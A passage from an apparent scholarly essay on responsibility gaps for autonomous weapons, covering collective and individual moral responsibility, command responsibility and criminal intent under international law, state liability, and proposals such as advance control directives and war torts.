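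A brigade is careful only if its soldiers are, and a soldier who expects the brigade to take the blame has less personal reason to ask about the weather. Asaro thinks commanders already feel less responsible as weapons become less predictable. Blaming the brigade can still restrain soldiers, because they often care about their unit's reputation and would all be affected if it lost budget or equipment. But it works only when it gives some of them a reason to act differently.

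*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that a responsibility gap, where nobody can be blamed for a harm, is not always a problem to fix. This could be relevant to Miller's case of a possible suicide bomber near a crowd, where people may die whatever the commander chooses, and blame might add a heavy burden to a choice with no good option. The ambulance case is different, because asking about the training pictures might have prevented the deaths without sacrificing anybody.

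Taylor's second doubt affects group-agent responsibility more than joint responsibility, because joint responsibility falls on people who can explain what they did, feel guilt and stand trial. But people are jointly responsible only if they acted or neglected something together, so joint responsibility is hard to extend along the supply chain. In the ambulance case, the models that cover more of the contributors give the victims less of what they need.

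### Reducing the gap to older problems

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, questions whether artificial intelligence creates a new kind of responsibility gap. He argues that the gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we think of the machine's agency. Either we keep looking for responsible individuals and face the problem of many hands, or we stop looking for them and accept that collective agents can be responsible.

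If we treat the munition in the ambulance case as equipment, the only agents are the engineers, officials and soldiers, and it is hard to find the responsible people among so many. Some philosophers instead treat machines as members of a group. On that view the munition and the soldiers act together, and the question is whether the group they form can be responsible.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* comes close to the first reading. It compares artificial intelligence to the Golem, a clay figure that Rabbi Loew brings to life in Jewish legend. The Golem has one maker, whereas a modern system has engineers, data curators, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users. The paper attributes the gaps to fragmented institutions, not to uncertainty about whether the machine is an agent, so its remedy is to keep human contributions traceable.

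If this is right, autonomous weapons do not raise a responsibility problem that ordinary warfare lacks. Anyone who wants to prohibit them *only* because responsibility is hard to locate would then have to explain why many conventional strikes should not be prohibited for the same reason. They could answer that autonomous weapons make such cases more common or harder to investigate, but that is a difference of degree.

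The Golem legend also suggests a problem for the reduction, because the legend does not involve many hands. Sparrow's argument would still apply to an inventor who built and launched a learning weapon alone. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, attributes the responsibility gap partly to the dilution of agency in large design teams, but also to the causal distance between designers and the outcome, and a lone designer can be far from the outcome too. Llorca Albareda could call the inventor's case an ordinary question about risk, but that would add a third old problem to his two.

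He still tries to identify what distinguishes the gap in AI from those in other fields, and he criticises AI ethics for paying too little attention to its own disciplinary boundaries. For weapons, the reduction is most useful as a test of proposed solutions. A solution that relies on collective agency has to overcome Taylor's and Collins's doubts, and one that relies on the many hands involved has to show who was at fault.

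### Why responsibility does not create control

A different objection is that we cannot infer control from responsibility. *Who is controlling whom?* notes that both philosophy and law treat control of one's actions as a requirement for responsibility. To show that the four organisations are responsible for the ambulance, we therefore first have to show that they controlled the munition in the relevant way.

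This objection also applies in practice, because blaming the whole chain for past deaths does not give anyone the power to prevent more. Suppose an inquiry holds the whole chain responsible, and the brigade launches the same munition in the snow the next day. The program still cannot recognise an ambulance, the operator still cannot call the munition back, and the brigade still does not know which pictures the company used.

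Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent and diverts attention from "control gaps". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* likewise separates the difficulty of identifying who is to blame from a misalignment of control. In the ambulance case, better records might show exactly who omitted the winter pictures, but the program would still fail in the next snowfall. A reliable abort button might save the next ambulance even if we never discover who was to blame for this one.

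Changing who can intervene affects control more directly. *Who is controlling whom?* proposes, for example, that a human should make the decision while an AI system advises and can veto it. A munition with such a veto might abort an attack if it could not distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle. The veto would add a way to stop the attack without changing who was to blame for earlier ones, but it would help only if the system detected its own uncertainty.

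The objection succeeds against anyone who uses collective responsibility as proof of control or as a substitute for it. It is weaker against the argument that control requires collective responsibility, because that argument assumes that a collective already has enough control and knowledge. But the objection does require defenders of that argument to show independently that the collective has both. In the ambulance case, they would have to identify a working connection between the people who knew about the pictures and those who could have cancelled the launch.

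### What prospective duties can change

The best reply to the objection is that responsibility includes duties before an attack, not only blame after it. People who know in advance what they must watch for and when they must refuse may act differently. The engineers may record the weather in each training picture, the procurement agency may ask for winter tests, and the operator may decline to launch when snow falls. The prospect of blame can support these duties, even though blame itself comes too late for the victims.

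Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four organisations has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the problem with snow if nobody has told it to look, and a 30 per cent chance if it has a duty to look. If these chances are independent, giving all four the duty raises the probability that at least one notices from about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴) to about 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). However, only the brigade can keep the munition on the ground that day. If the other three do not report what they find, the chance that the brigade knows is still 30 per cent. It rises to 76 per cent only if they also have a duty to warn the brigade and do so.

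Even then, the brigade must act on the warning. An operator who refuses to launch has little control if an officer can give the job to somebody else. A duty to refuse therefore needs a rule that suspends the launch until someone has investigated the operator's objection. Such a rule answers the practical objection because it changes who can stop an attack, which blaming the group does not do.

Sceptics can accept all this and still ask who has the duties. Collins would assign them to the separate organisations and people in the chain. She acknowledges that what each must do often depends on what the others do, but argues that this is true of all duties and does not give the group an additional duty. On her account, the company must warn the brigade and the brigade must listen, but the pair has no further duty. If she is right, the reply shows that people should plan their duties together,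 but not that a collective has to bear them.

*Find the Gap* discusses another approach, the philosopher Astola's proposal to help groups develop stable character traits that make wrongdoing less likely, instead of concentrating on blame for the past. This might suit a brigade, which has traditions and trains its members together. But *Find the Gap* points out that the proposal requires a collective identity, whereas many different organisations usually enable and deploy an autonomous system.

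### Prohibition or a return to individual duties

People who reject collective responsibility as a solution to the responsibility gap can still disagree about what to do. They might be what *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls "fatalists", who think the gap is irresolvable, or "deflationists", who think it is not a real problem because existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

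One conclusion is that states should prohibit autonomous weapons. Schieman summarises Sparrow as arguing that no such weapon could satisfy *jus in bello*, the principles for conduct in war, insofar as they require that someone be properly responsible for unjustified killing. Galliott and Forge attribute to Matthias and Sparrow the claim that "no individual or group has sufficient control". That claim goes further than Sparrow's argument, which considers the programmers, the officer and the machine one at a time. Taylor's and Collins's doubts supply part of the missing argument by showing that collective responsibility is often unavailable or unhelpful. A prohibition on Sparrow's grounds would also require that no individual can answer for the deaths and that someone must be answerable for some of them. Galliott and Forge's text rejects the responsibility gap as a justification for a ban,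 arguing that people often stretch the conditions for responsibility too far.

The other conclusion is that we should return to individual duties. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, points out that the argument for a gap depends on the premise that commanders do not control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, which he rejects. In the ambulance case, the commander did not choose the ambulance but could have kept the munition on the ground. Himmelreich also begins to develop a more general theory, on which superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

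A mathematical result by Braham and van Hees, which Jiang and Naumov report, lends this conclusion some support. It concerns procedures like the panel of three officers who vote on separate questions. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision. An army that wants one person to answer for the whole strike therefore has a reason to let one person decide. But a commander who decides alone would still not know about the summer pictures unless the others did their duties.

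There is also a practical reason to look at individuals first. Blaming "the chain" may satisfy the wish for a culprit but hide the particular defect that caused the disaster. Investigators who ask who was supposed to check the pictures, and what prevented them, are more likely to bring about a winter test.

The two conclusions differ most when everyone has done their duty and the munition still hits an ambulance, because no one can then be blamed for neglecting a duty. How often this happens depends on the weapon and where people use it. An army might therefore have good reason to use a munition over an empty sea, where one officer can know enough to refuse a launch, and to keep it away from a town, where no officer can.

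## Command responsibility and individual criminal liability

A duty to keep a weapon away from a town is more effective if a court can punish the officer who neglects it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only individuals, so after an unlawful attack a prosecutor has to identify particular people in the chain of command and prove a crime against each. Commanders may be liable for war crimes they commit themselves, such as ordering an attack on civilians, and for their subordinates' crimes through command responsibility, also called superior responsibility because it applies to civilian leaders too.

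### The elements of command responsibility

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, was the first treaty to contain the doctrine. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches, make sure that their troops know the rules, and discipline or prosecute offenders. Under Article 86, superiors do not escape responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew enough to expect it and did not do what they could to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, turns this into a rule for criminal trials. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds the same basic elements in every version:

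1. One person is the superior of another.
2. The superior knows that the subordinate has committed a crime or is about to, or the law treats the superior as if he or she knew.
3. The superior fails to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime.

The first element depends on "effective control", which means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Rank is evidence of this but does not settle it. ICC judges listed other signs when they tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. These included whether he could move or withdraw units, whether the troops followed his orders, whether he could promote and discipline them, and whether he controlled their weapons and money. The judges convicted him in 2016, but the Appeals Chamber acquitted him two years later because it thought they had underestimated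 how hard it was for him to investigate troops in a foreign country. What counts as a reasonable measure therefore depends heavily on the circumstances.

The versions differ most on knowledge. Actual knowledge is always enough, but each text also accepts something less:

| Text | What is enough without actual knowledge |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | The superior had information that should have led him or her to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen |
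| Statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda | The superior "had reason to know" |
| Rome Statute, military commanders | The commander should have known in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, civilian superiors | The superior consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

Suppose soldiers are beating prisoners. One colonel has reports of the beatings on his desk but never opens them, and another has no reports because she never asked for any. The first could be liable under all the rules for military commanders, because he had the information. The second had none, so she is probably liable only under the Rome Statute, and only if a commander doing the job properly would have found out.

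### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

If an autonomous weapon could count as a subordinate, command responsibility would seem to close the responsibility gap, because the commander would be liable for failing to prevent what the weapon did, even without having intended it. In an article on autonomous cyber weapons, the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias defend this reading, arguing that a commander's control over such a weapon resembles control over soldiers, since the commander can withdraw it, replace it, or restrict it to an area, a period or a type of target.

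Spadaro replies that commanders do all this with every kind of weapon. An army can withdraw a howitzer or restrict where it fires, but that doesn't make the howitzer a subordinate. Several signs of effective control, such as promotion and discipline, make sense only for people. Training soldiers also works differently, because it relies on their common sense and basic morality and can be backed by the threat of punishment.

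Lawyers also disagree about whether the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, with a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. Some think a superior can be liable even if the subordinate has an excuse. If a soldier with a serious mental illness kills a prisoner, a court may not be able to punish the soldier, but the killing is still unlawful and the superior should have prevented it. Buchan and Tsagourias extend this argument to machines. A weapon can perform the forbidden act of attacking civilians, and they think this is enough to make its commander liable. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. She also points out that the doctrine includes duties to punish subordinates or hand them over to prosecutors, and a commander can do neither with a weapon.

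The point about punishment is not conclusive, because the ICC treats preventing, punishing and reporting crimes as separate duties, and a commander may be able to prevent a machine's attack. Her comparison with other weapons is stronger. If the ability to restrict a weapon made it a subordinate, officers could be liable as superiors for whatever their equipment did, and requiring a subordinate's crime would serve no purpose.

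Even the broader reading might not cover the weapons that cause the most concern. Buchan and Tsagourias associate effective control with constant monitoring and the ability to correct the weapon or abort its mission. Nobody has that control over an out-of-the-loop weapon once it is in the air. States could amend the law to cover such cases, but Spadaro warns that people who are not at fault would then be convicted. Kiener found the same problem with declarations, but a conviction might also lead to a prison sentence.

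### Responsible command as a standard for control

Command responsibility can also be useful in designing weapons, whether or not a weapon is a subordinate. Matthew T. Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), proposes to define meaningful human control as the control that makes responsible command possible. This Miller is a US Army lawyer, not the philosopher Seumas Miller. On his definition, the design of an autonomous weapon must let commanders do the following:

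- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Roff and Moyes wanted a human to exercise legal judgment over each attack. Matthew Miller observes that commanders control an operation through rules of engagement, protected areas and limits on who may approve a risky strike, and have never controlled each pull of a trigger. An out-of-the-loop weapon could therefore be under meaningful human control if a commander understood it, restricted it to two hours over an empty stretch of sea, and could recover its records afterwards.

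Unlike most definitions of meaningful human control, this gives engineers something definite to build. It is less helpful for assigning blame. Matthew Miller argues that commanders' duties to train their forces and to investigate and remedy possible violations allow for accountability even when a weapon does something unforeseen. These duties do ensure that somebody has to explain the attack and correct the problem. But a commander who trained the crews well, set sensible limits and investigated promptly has fulfilled them, so a court cannot convict that commander of neglecting them.

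### When the weapon is only a means

If the weapon is a means of attack and not a subordinate, command responsibility still applies to crimes by the people who use it. If an operator deliberately launches a munition at a crowded market, the operator's superior is liable for knowing about the plan and doing nothing, or for learning of the attack later and protecting the operator. A superior of programmers could be liable in the same way if the programmers committed a war crime.

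Spadaro derives several practical duties from this. Superiors should make sure that operators know how the weapon works, how it may malfunction and how to deactivate it. They should also understand the weapon well enough to judge whether it can comply with the law in a given place, and they should obtain reports on its attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias would add a duty to keep up with the technology. A commander who knew that a software update would make the weapon more accurate, for example, could be negligent for not installing it.

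An autonomous weapon's first malfunction often makes no one criminally liable, because the operator did not expect it and so committed no crime for which a superior could answer. But it puts both of them on notice. If they expect the weapon to malfunction in the same way again, the operator may commit a crime by launching it, and the superior may be liable for allowing the launch. To avoid liability, they may then have to ground the weapon until engineers have reprogrammed it.

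Operators and commanders also remain liable for their own attacks. This is where prosecutors need to show what they intended or knew.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how criminal law would treat unlawful attacks with these weapons. In the easiest case, an officer who programs a weapon to kill civilians has *direct intent*, and the weapon's autonomy is no defence. *Indirect intent* is also enough for criminal liability. Someone who wants to destroy a radar, but is practically certain that the weapon will attack civilians instead, cannot argue in defence that harming civilians was not the aim.

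People who only take a risk are harder to convict. *Recklessness* means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk that one's conduct will cause a forbidden result. Continental lawyers use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for people who foresee the result and accept it or reconcile themselves to it.

Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime if someone commits it "wilfully" and it kills or seriously injures people. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads "wilfully" as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have agreed, though some scholars dispute this. Under the Rome Statute, "intentionally" directing an attack at civilians is a war crime whether or not it kills anyone. The Statute's general rule requires "intent and knowledge", which the International Criminal Court's Appeals Chamber has interpreted as virtual certainty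 about the consequences. Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough, but they disagree about whether *dolus eventualis* is.

Suppose the lieutenant had known about the munition's heat fault, and therefore about the 88 per cent chance of hitting at least one of the twenty civilian vehicles on the road. If she launched anyway, hoping to hit none of them, she would be reckless and might be guilty under the Protocol. Under the Rome Statute, she could argue that 88 per cent is not virtual certainty. With fifty vehicles on the road, the chance would be 1 − (9/10)⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent, and her argument would be much weaker. Courts do not use percentages like these, and they might treat the deaths as incidental to an attack on the launchers. The prosecutor would then have to prove that she knew the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage or, under the Rome Statute,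 "clearly" excessive.

How much users must know is also unsettled. Some experts think users need to understand how the weapon reaches its decisions, while others think they need to know only its likely effects. Bo and colleagues point out that complying with the laws of war is largely a collective activity, so nobody can check everything and users may normally assume that others did their part in good faith. Legal reviews of new weapons can help because their conclusions end up in the manuals. If a user ignores the limits in the manual, prosecutors can use that as evidence of intent or knowledge.

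Neither treaty makes negligent attacks a war crime, although some states punish certain ones under their own law or treat them as disciplinary offences. Even negligence may be hard to prove when people tend to trust automated systems too much and the weapon's design conceals its errors. Liability for failing to abort an attack is also uncertain, because states could not agree on a general rule about omissions when they negotiated the Rome Statute. An operator who watches a weapon turn towards civilians and does nothing may therefore not have committed the attack in the legal sense.

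### Convicting individuals for a group's crime

Courts also convict individuals for crimes that a group carried out, even if someone else did the killing. The Yugoslavia tribunal did this under the doctrine of *joint criminal enterprise*. In 1999 it decided the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had entered the village of Jaskići with an armed group. Five men were killed there, and no evidence showed that Tadić had shot any of them. The judges convicted him of the killings because the group shared a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region, and deaths were a foreseeable result.

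To convict someone under the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, a prosecutor must prove that several people shared a plan to commit a crime, or a plan that involved committing one, and that the accused contributed to it. In the basic form, all the participants intend the crime. A related form covers organised systems of abuse such as concentration camps. The extended form, which the Yugoslavia tribunal applied to Tadić, covers crimes outside the plan if they were foreseeable and the accused willingly took the risk. It is controversial because a court can use it to convict someone of an intentional killing that the person did not intend. The court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia refused to apply the extended form because it did not find a sufficient basis for it in the customary law of the 1970s.

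The ICC uses *co-perpetration* instead, because the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime "jointly with another". In its first conviction, in 2012, the court found Thomas Lubanga guilty of recruiting child soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He and others had planned to build an army to take control of a region. Raising an army is not a crime in itself, but the judges found that this plan would lead to the recruitment of children in the ordinary course of events. Each co-perpetrator must have the required intent and knowledge, and must make an essential contribution, meaning that he or she could have prevented the crime by withholding that contribution.

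These doctrines resemble Seumas Miller's theory of joint action because the participants act on a shared plan and each is responsible for the whole result, but the court convicts only the individuals. The doctrines require a plan that includes the crime or can be expected to lead to it. The engineers and intelligence staff in the valley case had no such plan, and neither doctrine punishes people just for failing to pool what they know.

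### One strike and four defendants

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone over a desert road to attack its enemy's fuel tankers. The drone destroys a tanker delivering drinking water and kills fourteen villagers queuing beside it with cans.

A programmer at a defence company had trained the software two years before the war. She wrote in her test report that it could not tell water tankers from fuel tankers. The officer who approved the drone warned in the manual against using it where water tankers operate. The commander ordered the flight without reading the manual. The operator launched the drone and saw the people with cans on the video. He had twenty seconds to abort but assumed the drone had detected fuel.

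| Defendant | Possible charge | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Aiding a war crime | Somebody else committed the crime, and her work had a substantial effect on it and a close enough connection with the war. She knew that she was assisting a crime and, at the ICC, acted in order to facilitate it |
| Approving officer | Aiding a war crime | The same, with the approval as the contribution |
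| Commander | Unlawful attack | He intended to attack civilians or was virtually certain that this would happen. Under the Protocol, recklessness may be enough |
| Commander | Command responsibility | The operator committed a crime under his effective control. He knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it |
| Operator | Unlawful attack | He had the required intent or knowledge at launch. Otherwise, he had it when he failed to abort, and the law treats that failure as an attack |

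All four would probably be acquitted. The programmer and the approving officer disclosed the danger. The commander was careless, but he did not know about the problem with water tankers, so he was neither certain of the harm nor reckless about it. The operator had good reason to doubt the drone, but if he honestly believed it was attacking a fuel tanker, he did not intend to attack civilians. That belief is his best defence, because a court might convict him for not aborting the attack if it thought he had realised his mistake.

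The commander is acquitted because "should have known" refers to a subordinate's crime, and an honest mistake by the operator is not a crime. A superior's carelessness is enough for command responsibility only if a subordinate acted with a more culpable state of mind. The charges of aiding also require that someone else committed a crime. This leaves a gap in criminal liability, though perhaps not in moral responsibility, since we can reasonably blame the commander for not reading the manual and the operator for ignoring what he saw.

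The result changes if the commander receives a report of the deaths and orders the same flight a week later. He and the operator now know that the drone attacks water tankers and when the water arrives, so launching it at that hour would be at least reckless. If deliveries are regular enough to make another strike on villagers virtually certain, the Rome Statute could also apply.

Suppose that the commander and the operator want to punish the village for sheltering enemy fighters, and agree to use the drone because its known weakness will make the deaths look like an accident. They could be guilty as co-perpetrators. So could the approving officer if he deleted the warning as an essential part of the plan. If he was not a co-perpetrator but intentionally helped, knowing what the group intended, he could be liable under another provision of the Rome Statute, which covers contributions to a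 group's crime. The programmer's honest work before the war still would not make her a participant.

### Meaningful human command

Prosecutors in these cases need evidence of who knew what before the launch. Armies could create it by having commanders record their decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes such records for when events will move too fast or too slowly for a human supervisor, or when one person would have to watch too many machines at once. Commanders would first rehearse possible situations in simulations, which could slow down a cyber attack or speed up weeks of undersea surveillance. They would then sign an "advance control directive" stating what the system may do when they cannot intervene.

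Devitt models the military directive on the advance care directive, in which patients decide which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. The military version would describe, among other things, the system and the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and the records it must keep. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. Devitt argues that misleading information undermines the directive, just as it undermines a patient's consent.

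Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They start from mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They would give machines similar freedom, and even the equivalent of a rank, though only to mark what a machine is fit to do. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to deployment, so responsibility never disappears. But they want military structures to ensure accountability at the level of the unit, which does not identify a person to prosecute.

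### Whether a written directive fixes responsibility

Hepworth and colleagues imagine an evacuation that makes a good test case. A commander sends an unmanned vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. He chooses a route and tells the vehicle to contact him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. When its message doesn't get through at first, the vehicle takes the detour on its own because this fits the commander's overall aim. He receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

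In their story the soldier survives, but suppose an enemy drone had killed him on the detour before the message arrived. The commander could cite his order and say that he had not approved the longer route. Approving it later would not change what he had intended or known when the vehicle turned off. His responsibility would depend on whether he knew beforehand that the vehicle might relax his limit when it lost contact. If he did, his real order was "5 per cent unless you cannot reach me", and the directive should have included that exception. Devitt avoids this problem by assuming that the system cannot depart from what its directive authorises, but this removes some of the flexibility that Hepworth and colleagues value.

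In the tanker case, too, if a directive had stated that the drone could not recognise water tankers, and the commander had read and signed it, he could not plead ignorance. If the directive had omitted this limitation, his signature would show that he relied on incomplete information, and investigators would turn to whoever prepared it. Either way, the directive would help to identify a person, but it would not supply the intent or knowledge that a conviction requires.

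Preparing the document raises the problem of many hands again. Devitt wants commanders to work with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and operational staff, and suggests giving senior leaders a suitable summary. But in the valley case, a summary left out the lorries. She also warns that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody anticipated in earlier conversations. Machines may be easier to plan for, since engineers can restrict what they do. Even so, the commander who signs needs enough time and expert help to question what the others have written, and the authority to refuse the mission if their answers are not good enough.

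## Liability of states and armed forces

After the drone strike on the water tanker, a criminal court would probably acquit the programmer, the approving officer, the commander and the operator. The villagers' state could still bring a claim against the state that sent the drone, under the law of state responsibility. Bo and colleagues call this law the baseline framework for violations of the laws of war. They describe state responsibility as collective, because a state meets its obligations through many people acting at different stages.

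State liability is a form of group-agent responsibility, because the state remains liable after the officers retire and the government changes, and what it owes does not depend on how much each officer was to blame. Conradie and others discuss the responsibility of military units, but international law treats a battalion or an air force as an organ of its state and holds the state responsible. The villagers' state would therefore have no separate claim against the drone squadron.

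### Attribution and breach

The main rules are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law, which binds all states. A state commits a wrongful act if:

1. an act or omission breaches one of its international obligations, and
2. that act or omission is attributable to the state.

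The articles do not require fault or damage. Whether either matters depends on the obligation the state breached.

The approving officer, the commander and the operator in the tanker case all belong to the armed forces, so their conduct is easy to attribute to the deploying state. The villagers' state does not have to choose between them. The programmer worked for a private company, so her conduct counts as the deploying state's only if she acted on that state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopted her conduct as its own. Even if none of these applies, the deploying state may be liable for its own failure to review what she built.

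The harder question is which obligation the strike breached. The claim might rest on any of four rules:

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Tanker strike |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Forbids making civilians the object of an attack | Doubtful, because the commander and the operator meant to destroy fuel. Some lawyers think only deliberate attacks on civilians breach this rule |
| Indiscriminate attacks | Forbids attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at a military target or whose effects they cannot limit | Possible, because the drone could not tell water tankers from fuel tankers |
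| Proportionality | Forbids attacks that users expect to cause excessive civilian harm | Doubtful, because the rule concerns expected harm, and nobody expected these deaths |
| Precautions | Requires everything feasible to verify the target, and cancellation if it turns out not to be military | Strong, because the commander had not read the manual and the operator had twenty seconds to react to the people with cans |

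The claim would probably succeed under the rule on precautions. Carelessness that is not a war crime can still breach this rule, so the state may be liable even though none of the four individuals committed a crime. It is less certain how much care the rule requires. Some experts apply the standard of what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available, but others dispute this standard.

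The valley case is harder because the intelligence staff knew about the lorries and the engineers knew about the mistakes, but nobody knew both. Bo and colleagues report two views of how a state meets its obligations in such a process. On one view, a single person, such as the commander, must make all the legal judgments for an attack. The state would then have a good defence if the commander acted reasonably on the summaries. On the other view, the whole chain of command shares the task of complying with the law. A claimant could then argue that the state's agents had the necessary knowledge between them and could feasibly have combined it. This argument would be weaker if the engineers worked for a private company that never told the army about the mistakes.

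The second view is close to the argument that control requires collective responsibility. It also implies that a state has what Bo and colleagues call a "meta-responsibility" to organise the chain of command so that the people in it can obey the law. States agree that a responsible chain of command is important but have not settled what one looks like for autonomous weapons.

### Accidents and malfunctions

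Suppose instead that nobody was careless. The engineers tested the drone thoroughly, the commander read the manual, and no one was visible on the video, but a rare combination of heat and dust led the drone to attack the water tanker. States disagree about cases like this. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such" (IHL is international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war). Switzerland has argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even when a weapon malfunctions.

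The Swiss and American positions may be closer than they seem. The Swiss statement concerns *unlawful* acts, so it does not clearly make every malfunction unlawful. The American phrase "as such" leaves open the possibility that some malfunctions involve a breach. For example, a state that skipped the tests before fielding a drone could hardly call a resulting malfunction a pure accident.

Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers could list a weapon's possible failures during development and classify them, for instance as "accidents" or "errors". Investigators could use this list, although it becomes harder to write as weapons become less predictable. The state would also be classifying its own future failures and would have a reason to call many of them accidents.

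There is no agreed error rate above which a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time would be unlawful, and whether we should compare it with a human soldier. They think the answer depends on the case. The same drone might be lawful over a naval battle but unlawful over a road that civilians regularly use.

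### Duties before an attack

States also have obligations that apply in peacetime. They must give their armed forces legal advisers, train them in the laws of war and investigate serious violations. Parties to Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons. These duties cover decisions made years before an attack, which are hard to prosecute in criminal courts. A state that bought a drone without reviewing it might be liable for that failure alone.

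In practice, such claims are difficult to prove. States have no agreed standard for legal reviews and do not have to publish the results. A weapon that keeps learning may also need repeated reviews. Several of the duties require only reasonable efforts, so a badly trained crew is not by itself proof that its state broke the law. Other states rarely complain about a missing review before any of their people have been harmed. A claimant is therefore likely to learn about the review only after a strike, and only if the attacking state discloses the documents.

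A state that supplies the weapon can also be liable. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, but lawyers disagree about whether it must also intend to help. The rule would probably not apply to an ally that sold the drone without knowing that the buyer would use it near water tankers. It might apply if the ally kept sending spare parts after the first strike, although the ally could still argue that it never intended an attack on villagers.

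### Who pays whom

A state that commits a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, make full reparation and, if the circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". It also makes that party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The article closely follows the wording of a rule in the Hague Convention of 1907. Because it covers "all" acts, a state cannot escape liability by showing that a soldier disobeyed orders.

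But Article 91 does not establish a court, and governments usually settle such claims between themselves. After their 1998–2000 war, Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed to let a claims commission decide what each owed the other. In 2009, the commission awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $164 million. Individuals have had less success. Relatives of people killed in a NATO attack on a bridge in the Serbian town of Varvarin sued Germany, but the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim in 2006. It held that such claims under international law belonged to the victims' home state.

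The villagers therefore depend on their government to bring a claim. The government may not want to quarrel with a powerful ally, or it may have invited the foreign air force in. If the government itself launched the drone in a civil war, another state is unlikely to claim on the villagers' behalf, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I would not apply because the Protocol covers only international conflicts. Even a government that wants to claim needs a court or commission whose authority the other state accepts.

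### Why the International Criminal Court tries persons

Article 25 of the Rome Statute allows the International Criminal Court to try only "natural persons", meaning human beings. At the 1998 conference that drafted the Statute, France proposed letting the court also try organisations such as companies, though not states. The proposal failed partly because many countries did not recognise the criminal liability of organisations. The court acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, and those countries' courts could not have tried an organisation first. The delegates also ran out of time to agree on the details.

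The Nuremberg tribunal had more power over organisations. It declared the SS and several other Nazi bodies criminal, which allowed later courts to convict individuals for belonging to them. But it refused to declare the German General Staff and High Command criminal, because it found that the officers in those posts did not form a group or organisation in the required sense. This reasoning resembles Collins's distinction between an organised agent and people who merely have something in common. Even a court with power over organisations may therefore find it hard to decide which soldiers make up the guilty organisation.

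States have also been reluctant to treat one another as criminals. The International Law Commission included "international crimes" of states in earlier drafts of its articles, but dropped the term before adopting the final version in 2001. Under the Rome Statute, an individual's conviction does not affect a state's responsibility, so a court could convict the commander of a war crime while his state also owed compensation for the same strike.

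### War torts

State responsibility still requires a breach, so the villagers may receive nothing if the strike was an accident. To close this gap, Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts" in 2016. In ordinary law, a *tort* is a wrong for which the victim can claim damages, usually without proving a crime. Crootof argued that war torts are needed because autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Her proposal would make the state liable for serious violations of the laws of war.

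In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extends the idea to armed conflict in general. States would pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts, and prosecutors could still charge individuals with war crimes. In the tanker case, the villagers would only need to show that the state's drone caused the deaths, not who had read the manual or whether the deaths were an accident.

States already accept something similar for objects that fall from space. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars. But falling satellites are rare, and governments do not launch them to cause damage. A state at war might face thousands of claims, many from its enemy.

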